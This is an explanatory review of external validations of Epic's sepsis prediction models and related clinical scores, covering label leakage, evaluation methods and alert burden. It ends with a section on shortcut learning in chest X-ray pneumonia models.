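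### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83.

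At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians who assessed each flagged patient once would have had to assess about eight to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would have needed 109 assessments per case if they had reassessed patients every time a score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

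Figures in the same article show how the alerts overlapped with what doctors were already doing. Antibiotics count as timely here if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Some counts are approximate because they come from a rounded percentage.

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 660 | 183 | 843 |
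| Not flagged | about 1,030 | about 680 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,690 | about 860 | 2,552 |

The model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only about 21% of those not treated promptly, who most needed an alert.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital would do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic argued that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in live use it would probably have identified 183 people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

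The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed at least as many cases as the 67% missed at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The 183 patients are the best argument for the model, since an earlier alert might have saved some of them. To reach them, staff would have had to respond to alerts on roughly 6,900 stays, or 38 for each such patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each alert causes and how often staff begin to ignore alerts.

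### How much the definition of sepsis explains

Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, as the University of Michigan paraphrased him, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. His team used a definition closer to those of the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Those definitions rely on measurements and treatment records instead of bills.

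The definition of sepsis affects the AUROC because it determines which patients count as cases and which of their scores came early enough to count as predictions. Dutta and colleagues cite one study of the first model that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, and another that used a research definition called Sepsis-3 and found 0.77. These studies took place in different hospitals, so the definition may not account for all of the difference.

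Dutta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Epic's revised model on one set of patients against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. This 0.09 difference is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Michigan's result and Epic's figures, and part of it probably reflects timing, since the definitions date onset differently. It also comes from a different model, so it is only a rough guide to how much the definition contributed to that gap.

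Timing has a larger effect. When Kamran and colleagues tested the first model at Michigan, they kept the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only which scores they counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. This difference of 0.25 is larger than the gap between the AUROCs that Epic and Wong's team reported, so timing alone could have produced that gap.

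Differences between hospitals probably matter too. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) used billing codes to identify sepsis, as Epic had, and one of them worked for Epic. They still found an AUROC of only 0.73 across 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. The model outperformed the hospitals' existing warning score, which reached 0.62.

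Epic's reply therefore explains much of the gap, but like Optum's defence of its cost score, it is a weak defence of the product, because a high score after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis raises the AUROC without giving doctors any advance warning.

### Label leakage

A score may come too late even if it is calculated before the patient meets the sepsis criteria. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient is feverish and confused, and a doctor may suspect an infection and order a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses these orders as inputs, and its score rises above the alert threshold. An hour later, a laboratory result shows organ damage and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation would count the alert as a correct early prediction, although the doctor had already begun treatment. This is an example of label leakage, in which a model uses information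 that exists only because clinicians already suspect the condition.

Kamran and colleagues measured how often clinicians recognised sepsis before patients met the criteria for it. They studied 77,582 adult stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took four kinds of order as signs of recognition: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The percentage is high partly because the researchers accepted either of two definitions of sepsis, one of which requires a blood culture and antibiotics.

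They gave each stay the highest score the patient had reached before some cut-off time t,

$$M(t) = \max_{u < t} S(u)$$

where S(u) is the score at time u. They then moved the cut-off earlier, and also calculated sensitivity and PPV at Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
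| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The result also varied with the kind of order: counting only scores from before a blood culture gave 0.53, while counting only those from before fluids gave 0.61, almost the same as ignoring orders. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect a serious infection, so we would expect this pattern if the model's scores depended on their judgement. The university summarised the finding in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors suspicions* (2024).

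The fall may also have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but 22 at the time of the first suspicious order. To check this, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before treatment began in every group, though the difference shrank as the amount of data grew. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

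The comparison model couldn't use doctors' orders, so something else must have caused its fall of 0.09. If the same thing affected Epic's model equally, it would account for about three-fifths of that model's fall of 0.15, and leakage from doctors' orders would account for the rest. This division is crude because the two models use different data, but it suggests that leakage was only part of the problem. Neither model could predict sepsis well from the information available before clinicians had acted, and perhaps no model using those data could.

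The method may also make early prediction look worse than it is. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Because the method uses each patient's highest score, patients who stay longer have more chances to reach a high one, which would lower the AUROC of any model. Doctors may also order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. If some of these tests were routine, the strictest cut-off discarded scores that could still have helped.

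Studies at other hospitals also found that the score's alerts came late. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues reported in 2019, two years before the Michigan study, that the score reached 5 at a median of 7 hours after the first lactate test. TechTarget reported another comparison, in which clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before patients reached higher thresholds of 8 to 10.

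*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where doctors were receiving the alerts. The median warning time was 0 minutes. Of the 2,253 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half got the alert after sepsis had begun. When only alerts followed by sepsis within six hours counted as correct, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive value was 7.6%.

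### Why accuracy varied between hospitals

The Michigan results come from a large academic medical centre and might not apply elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The figures for each hospital appear in Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

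| Hospital | Stays with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

A condition being common doesn't by itself lower AUROC, so the explanation must lie in the patients. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness when everyone is sicker. A cancer patient on chemotherapy, for example, may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without sepsis, and so look much like a patient who has it.

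The model's AUROC is plausibly lower in hospitals where sepsis is more common, but nine hospitals are too few to establish this. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B, so the pattern depends mainly on those two. The researchers suggest that the model may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, although the lower rate of sepsis there would tend to reduce the PPV.

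### Epic's other scores

Patel and colleagues searched for every published external validation of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and over 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five scores.

| Score | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
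| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration score did almost exactly as well as Epic said, and the readmission score did slightly worse. The End-of-Life Care Index did much worse, partly because of who was in the studies. Two of the three included only cancer patients, whose risks of death are more alike and so harder to rank. The third covered older adults in general and found 0.82, still below Epic's figure.

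The pooled sepsis figure of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range, but it draws on only three studies. Nine of its eleven entries are hospitals in the study by Lyons and colleagues. The other two are the Michigan studies by Wong's and Kamran's teams, which cover overlapping dates, so the analysis probably counts some patients twice. It doesn't include the study that found 0.83 using diagnosis codes. Because results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, the average is also a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Patel and colleagues make this point and advise hospitals to run a model in silent mode on their own patients before using it.

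Epic replied that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It said the advice to validate and customise locally matched its own guidance to customers. It also pointed to its current sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own data. That model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

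The reply is accurate about what the meta-analysis covers, but the first version was still in use. Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations were using it and 78 were using the second version.

A hospital can't rely on a good AUROC alone. Epic's Opioid Risk Score estimates the chance that a patient will develop opioid use disorder or overdose. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026), Hooker, Rossom and colleagues followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems for a year. The AUROC was 0.815, which they call excellent. Yet the score classified 99.6% of patients as low risk, and it had marked only 185 of the 2,362 who were diagnosed or overdosed as high risk, a sensitivity of 7.8%.

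The people who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis generally scored higher than the others, but few scored above the threshold. Of the 2,665 patients above it, about 6.9% had one of these outcomes, roughly 20 times the average rate. Lowering the threshold would find more cases but also wrongly flag more people, whom a label of "high opioid risk" might stigmatise or deprive of pain relief.

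### Sepsis Watch and the limits of stored data

Some sepsis models remain accurate at hospitals other than the one that developed them. Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 on Duke patients set aside during development. At the largest site, it was 0.918 for White patients and 0.911 for Black patients, according to the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

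One likely reason is that the researchers used the same definition of sepsis to train and test the model, which avoided the mismatch that complicates the Epic comparison. Duke had also defined sepsis by vital signs, laboratory results and a blood culture order, which depend less on local billing habits, and the model did not need retraining.

The comparison with Epic's 0.63 still makes Sepsis Watch look better than it should. Most people who come to an emergency department are clearly not septic, which makes ranking patients by risk easier than it is among those ill enough to be admitted. The study's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order, so it counts only patients in whom someone suspected infection, and Valan and colleagues didn't repeat Kamran's test of scores recorded before such orders. The study also isn't independent, because several of its authors work at the Duke institute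 that developed the model.

Its site-by-site results also show that a model can miss most cases at the site where its AUROC is highest. The emergency department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest rate of sepsis, about 1%. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that one alert in five would be correct, the model found only 27% of cases there, compared with 76% at the largest department.

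Like most of the other researchers here, Valan and colleagues used stored records, and a retrospective validation can't show that a tool helps patients. It can rule out some benefits, because an alert that came after the antibiotics were given can't have led to earlier treatment. But when the alert came first, the records don't show whether a doctor would have noticed the patient anyway or whether anyone would have acted on the warning.

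Live alerts make the records still harder to interpret. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets treatment before any organ damage appears, researchers will count the alert as a false positive. An alert may also prompt the blood culture and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition requires, and so help create the case it appears to have predicted. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in Houston.

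Changes in death rates are also hard to interpret without a proper comparison. In its reply to the Michigan study, Epic cited work at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one published study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. That study identified patients from billing codes, so if staff began to look harder for sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even with the same number of deaths.

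Care can still improve after a hospital adopts a tool that is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) followed two children's emergency departments before and after they adopted a commercial alert. The model predicted less well than its vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Before the alert was adopted, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, and each alert prompted clinicians to call a team meeting about the child, so the meetings may have sped up treatment as much as the model did.

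## Prospective validations of the revised sepsis model: how the method of counting changes the result

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022 and now relies largely on that version when replying to critics. Three groups of researchers have tested it on scores the software calculated live. All three found that it ranks patients well by the usual method, but their AUROCs range from 0.53 to 0.94, depending on which scores and patients they counted and how they defined sepsis.

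### What changed in version 2

The first model added up weighted facts about a patient. The second uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 100, and gives each resulting group a number. Training adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

Here x is the patient's data, F with subscript m−1 is the sum of the trees so far, h is the new tree, and ν is a small constant that limits how much one tree can change the prediction. Trees can learn that a fast pulse matters more in a patient with a fever, whereas a logistic regression gives the pulse the same weight in everyone unless its developers add a term that combines pulse and fever. According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic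 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new model uses 66 inputs, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. It still gives a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the score is not a probability.

Epic also replaced the billing-based training label with Sepsis-3. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that this is a current international consensus definition and that doctors from leading organisations helped choose it. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ function that has worsened by at least two points on a standard scale. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a culture of blood or another body fluid and a course of antibiotics at about the same time. These events are timed, unlike a bill, so the model can learn what patients look like in the hours before them. But the label still depends on what clinicians do,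 because a patient whom nobody cultures or treats can't count as a case.

The third change is that hospitals can train the model on their own records. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. The two smallest hospitals in one Massachusetts network had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so either would need nearly three years to collect enough alone.

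By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Results in four health systems

That validation covered 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025, including emergency visits that didn't lead to admission. The researchers worked at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four institutions had tuned the model to their own patients and were using it to alert staff. Sepsis developed in 7,401 encounters, or 3.3%.

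To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases. They excluded scores recorded after a patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | AUROC before clinicians acted | Share of sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 0.80 | 30.1% |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 0.82 | 15.4% |
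| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.90 | 20.0% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time outside researchers largely confirmed the developer's figures. The first version, run in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Comparing the two versions on the same patients gives better evidence of improvement than comparing 0.92 with the 0.63 that the first version scored in the 2021 Michigan study. That study covered only hospital stays, whereas half of the MetroHealth patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which makes ranking patients by risk easier, as it did for Sepsis Watch.

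The fifth column gives the clearest sign that the revision fixed something important. It repeats, with slight changes, the test for label leakage on which the first version did no better than guessing. The test counts only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture. With this restriction, the revised model's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Among the patients it detected, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

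A threshold of 14 at Michigan found the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If all four sites had used 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point, the model would have found fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. The model may therefore perform quite differently at a hospital that copies another's threshold.

The last column shows the effect of a rule that Epic recommends. Hospitals discard the model's scores from the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count (a routine test that counts the different cells in the blood), because the scores are unstable without it. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, without a blood count, had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them. The 60% sensitivity therefore covers only patients the model could score. If we count the excluded patients as missed,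 sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, although many of them were probably so ill on arrival that no alert was necessary.

Alerts were live throughout the study, so, as in Houston, they may have helped create some of the cases they appeared to predict. This is less likely to have inflated the results by much, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change at any site after the switch and staff were already receiving alerts from the first version.

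The four-system study audited the model's fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. The model's performance in each group mostly followed that group's rate of sepsis, and the researchers saw no clear exceptions. This is reassuring about how the model ranks patients, but the audit reported AUROCs and typical scores for each group, not the share of sepsis cases found at the alert threshold. Like any audit that uses the training label as its standard, it would also miss harm to a group whose infections doctors are slower to suspect.

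### Where the false alarms come from

Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version of the new model in silent mode at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area between August and October 2024. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of 31,951 stays (3.3%). At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, which may sound adequate. The counts look worse:

- Stays with sepsis that the model flagged: 0.62 × 1,049 ≈ 650
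- Stays without sepsis: 31,951 − 1,049 = 30,902
- Stays without sepsis that it flagged anyway: (1 − 0.876) × 30,902 ≈ 3,830

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{650}{650 + 3{,}830} \approx 14.5\%$$

Staff would have assessed about six patients without sepsis for each one with it. The PPV is this low because stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by 29 to 1. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 97.9%. The median warning time for the 650 detected cases was two hours.

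The average also hides what a single threshold does to patients of different ages.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |

Young patients seldom score as high as 25, even when they are about to develop sepsis. The model missed 35 of the 54 cases among people under 34, although it ranked patients in that group by risk at least as well as in any other. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Older patients often score above 25 without sepsis. They accounted for a quarter of all stays but about three in five false alarms (2,340 of 3,830).

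A hospital could set a lower threshold for younger patients. At a threshold of 25, the model raised only about 60 false alarms in this group, so there is room for more. Raising the threshold for older patients would spare staff many assessments, but the model would miss some of the cases it now finds, and sepsis is ten times as common in older patients as in younger ones. An audit based only on AUROC would have rated the model highest for people under 34.

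Differences by race were smaller. Sensitivity was 63.1% for White patients and 59.7% for Black patients, a gap that could easily be due to chance, since only 77 Black patients had sepsis. Specificity was 84.7% for White patients and 94.0% for Black patients. That difference may partly reflect age, but the study didn't break down its results by race and age together.

### Once per stay or once per score

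All the Tufts results above come from encounter-level evaluation, which counts each hospital stay once, using the model's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues took that score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86.

They then tried a form of prediction-level evaluation, which judges the scores as the model issues them. At every hour from the second onwards, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. With the same model, patients and threshold, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

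Encounter-level evaluation makes a model look better partly because it leaves out some mistakes. If an alert fires on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alert doesn't count as false, even though it falls outside the eight-hour window. Ten false alerts during one stay count as one.

The length of each patient's stay matters too, as it did in the Michigan leakage test. Suppose the scores were pure noise, with each one drawn independently from the same distribution. If we compare a sepsis patient who has c hours of scores with another patient who has h hours, then

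$$P(\text{the sepsis patient has the highest score}) = \frac{c}{c+h}$$

Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis stayed less than 4.7 hours. A sepsis patient with a full eight-hour window would have a higher maximum score than a patient with a 4.7-hour stay 63% of the time (8/12.7), even if the scores contained no information. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the true effect is much smaller, but it still makes the model look better.

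Using each patient's highest score overstates a model's performance where most patients without sepsis go home quickly, as at Tufts, but understates it where they stay for days. With the Michigan medians of 5 hours for sepsis patients and 86 for the others, the same formula gives 5/91, or about 5%. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) measured this effect with a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. The AUROC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08 when the two groups were observed for similar lengths of time.

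The four-system study also evaluated the model at the prediction level, where its AUROC for sepsis within the next four hours was 0.75 to 0.86. One reason the Tufts figure of 0.62 is lower is that all four systems had tuned the model and Tufts hadn't. This may not explain much, because the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones at the encounter level.

The other reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and then took a weighted average, so they only compared patients who had been in hospital for the same time. The four-system analysis pooled all the scores. Pooling raises a model's AUROC if the model gives higher scores soon after admission, when sepsis usually appears. In the Tufts data, 72% of cases appeared within 12 hours of admission.

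An invented example shows how large that credit can be. A model gives every patient a score of 20 in the first few hours and 5 afterwards. Sepsis soon follows 100 of 1,000 early scores and 90 of 9,000 later ones. Patients at the same hour all get the same score, so the model's hour-by-hour AUROC is 0.5. Its pooled AUROC is about 0.72, because more than half of the scores followed by sepsis are early and nine-tenths of the others are late. The real model also gives higher scores early on. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. No one has yet run both calculations on the tuned and untuned versions, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference each reason explains.

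Lichtner prefers prediction-level evaluation because hospitals run these models continuously, and a nurse who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. Tuttle and colleagues say neither method is enough alone, since prediction-level results depend on how far ahead the researchers look. The sensible choice seems to depend on what happens when a patient is flagged. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay makes roughly one decision per patient, so the encounter-level figures are relevant. If each high score interrupts someone, the prediction-level figures are closer to what staff will experience.

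### Alert burden and muting

The apparent workload depends heavily on how far ahead the researchers look. The figures below come from the four-system study, use the same thresholds throughout, and count every score above the threshold as an alert.

| When sepsis must begin for an alert to count as correct | AUROC | Alerts to assess per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 0.75 to 0.86 | 24 to 69 |
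| Within 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 | 21 to 35 |
| At any later time in the stay | 0.72 to 0.83 | 4 to 8 |

The AUROC is worst in the last row, where the workload looks lightest. Allowing more time between an alert and the onset of sepsis means many alerts once counted as false are counted as correct, but it also requires the model to predict events days away. An alert counted as correct because the patient develops sepsis a week later is unlikely to help the nurse who receives it.

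Hospitals usually limit repeated alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. In the Berlin data, a four-hour mute cut alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour. In the four US systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the total number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Muting can also hide the alerts that matter. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the prediction-level AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, which mutes later alerts as the real onset approaches. The 0.53 may exaggerate the harm, because an early alert could lead a nurse to watch the patient more closely, which the calculation doesn't count. But a hospital that chose the model for its AUROC of 0.86 and then muted repeat alerts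 would have no evidence that the model works nearly as well with muting.

### Which sepsis, and in which patients

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals in 2024. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, including SEP-1, the basis for federal quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a CDC definition for tracking sepsis across the population.

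| Definition | Cases | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. Across the three definitions, the AUROC rose with the time from arrival to sepsis, which is consistent with an effect of timing, but three definitions are too few to prove it. At thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity, PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, at 11.4%, compared with 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event, partly because more patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its model does best on SEP-1, using AUROC, or on Sepsis-3, using PPV.

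The mix of patients made an even larger difference. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. At the best-balanced threshold for this group, the model flagged more than a third of the patients, and about one in five flags was correct. The prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Like the first version, the model ranked patients less accurately in groups that were sicker.

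Dutta and colleagues also tested for label leakage and concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because they dated onset to the first culture or antibiotic, so nearly all the scores they had counted already came from before those events. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model's average precision also rose, which suggests that this cut-off changed the mix of patients, so leakage may explain only part of the fall. In the four-system data, however, the same kind of cut-off lowered the AUROC by 0.02 at most, so the effect of leakage is not fully settled.

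### How far the revision goes

The evidence for switching is strong for the hundred or so organisations still using version 1. In the four-system study, version 2 did better on the same patients at every site and every threshold, and it often warned before doctors had acted. The study's main gap is that it tested only tuned models. The Tufts results, which come from a single hospital system, suggest that an untuned model may still rank patients well at the encounter level.

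Whether a hospital with no sepsis model should install version 2 depends on what its staff can do with the alerts. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Their estimate of net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones, was positive only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. The alerts would therefore be better suited to prompting a quick bedside check by a nurse than to triggering automatic antibiotics.

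Limits on staff time can even reverse the ranking of models. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals to simulate sepsis alerts under different limits on capacity, and found that a model with a higher AUROC could produce a worse overall result. This can happen because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients at every level of risk, including patients a busy team will never reach. If the team can assess only ten patients a shift, the result depends on how many of the ten highest-scoring patients it can help.

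None of these studies measured whether version 2 changed treatment or saved lives. Two of them ran it in silent mode, so it couldn't have done either. The four health systems used it for live alerts, but that study was designed to measure accuracy and had no comparison group of patients treated without alerts.

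## Experiments on medical-image models: shortcuts and missed diagnoses by group

Researchers could trace label leakage in the sepsis models because those models use named inputs, such as antibiotic orders. An image model takes in only pixels and learns its own features during training, so researchers need experiments to find out what it relies on. Most of these models are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and turn the result into a probability for each label.

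Training favours any feature that predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the disease. If most of the pneumonia X-rays come from a hospital that puts a particular metal marker in the corner, a network can reduce its training error by recognising the marker. Researchers look for such shortcuts by testing a model at other hospitals, masking or swapping parts of the image, comparing patients matched for age and disease, or retraining the model after changing one thing in the data. They have mostly done this with research models built on public image collections, not with products that hospitals buy.

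### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

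The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same model reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore puts most pairs in the right order. If a is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other images that do, this crude rule gives

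$$\text{AUROC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

In the full dataset, about 91% of the X-rays showing pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. A rule that ignores the X-ray itself and predicts pneumonia only from the hospital therefore has an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

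A version of the network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken misidentified 14 of 30,450 X-rays from the two hospitals. The metal markers helped, but on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another version separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments had different scanners and different rates of pneumonia, so even a model built for one hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

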